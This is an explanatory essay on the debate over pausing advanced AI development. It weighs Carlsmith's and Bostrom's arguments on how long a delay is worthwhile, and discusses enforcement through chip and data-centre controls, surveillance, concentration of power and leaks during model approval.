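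A month earlier, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and had put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The pause was not meant to delay the rest of the industry and would have been a poor way to do it. OpenAI's rival Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company that pauses alone can make its own models safer, but its rivals can overtake it if the pause outlasts its lead.

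### The dispute over a longer pause

Supporters of a longer pause want time to learn how to control more capable systems before anyone builds them. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, weighs this benefit against the harm of waiting. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, he argues, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which danger one counts. He thinks safety researchers could easily achieve this for at least the first few years, while they solve the easiest problems.

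He also thinks that a large coalition of countries could prevent dangerous development for a few years by controlling chips and data centres. The coalition could tighten these controls as methods improved, and allow new systems once developers had shown them to be safe. Some companies now support part of this programme. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that racing forward regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

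Opponents of a long pause can accept that AI is dangerous and still think that pausing would make things worse. People who might have benefited from advanced AI would die in the meantime. Bostrom argues in recent work, which Carlsmith discusses, that the best delay for people now alive is usually a few years at most, even if the initial risk is very high, because the best length depends on how fast the risk falls. Existing dangers would also continue during the pause, and Pachocki himself expects that society will need powerful AI for defence, such as protecting infrastructure.

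Enforcing a pause has its own dangers. Governments might need surveillance far more intrusive than data centre inspections to be confident that nobody was improving algorithms in secret. A single international project, or one country strong enough to impose the pause on the others, would hold a great deal of power. Authoritarian governments could end up controlling the most powerful systems if they cheated while democracies kept to the limits. Carlsmith favours being able to pause, but he takes all these objections seriously.

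He describes another difficulty in ending a pause safely. Before approving a new model, international inspectors would need to see how its developers built it. If some inspectors passed this information to their own governments, secret projects would get the improved methods too, and the pause would fail sooner. A pause with no procedure for approving new models would avoid this leak, but companies and governments would have less reason to join or comply with it.

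A pause of two or three years is easier to justify than one of several decades. Safety researchers would probably make their easiest gains early, and the central estimate is that a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about two years to catch up. Each further year requires stricter limits on computation and closer surveillance, and probably improves safety less. This judgement depends on how fast safety research would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that the main rivals join. If one of them keeps training at full speed, the others gain only the time that rival needs to catch up with them.
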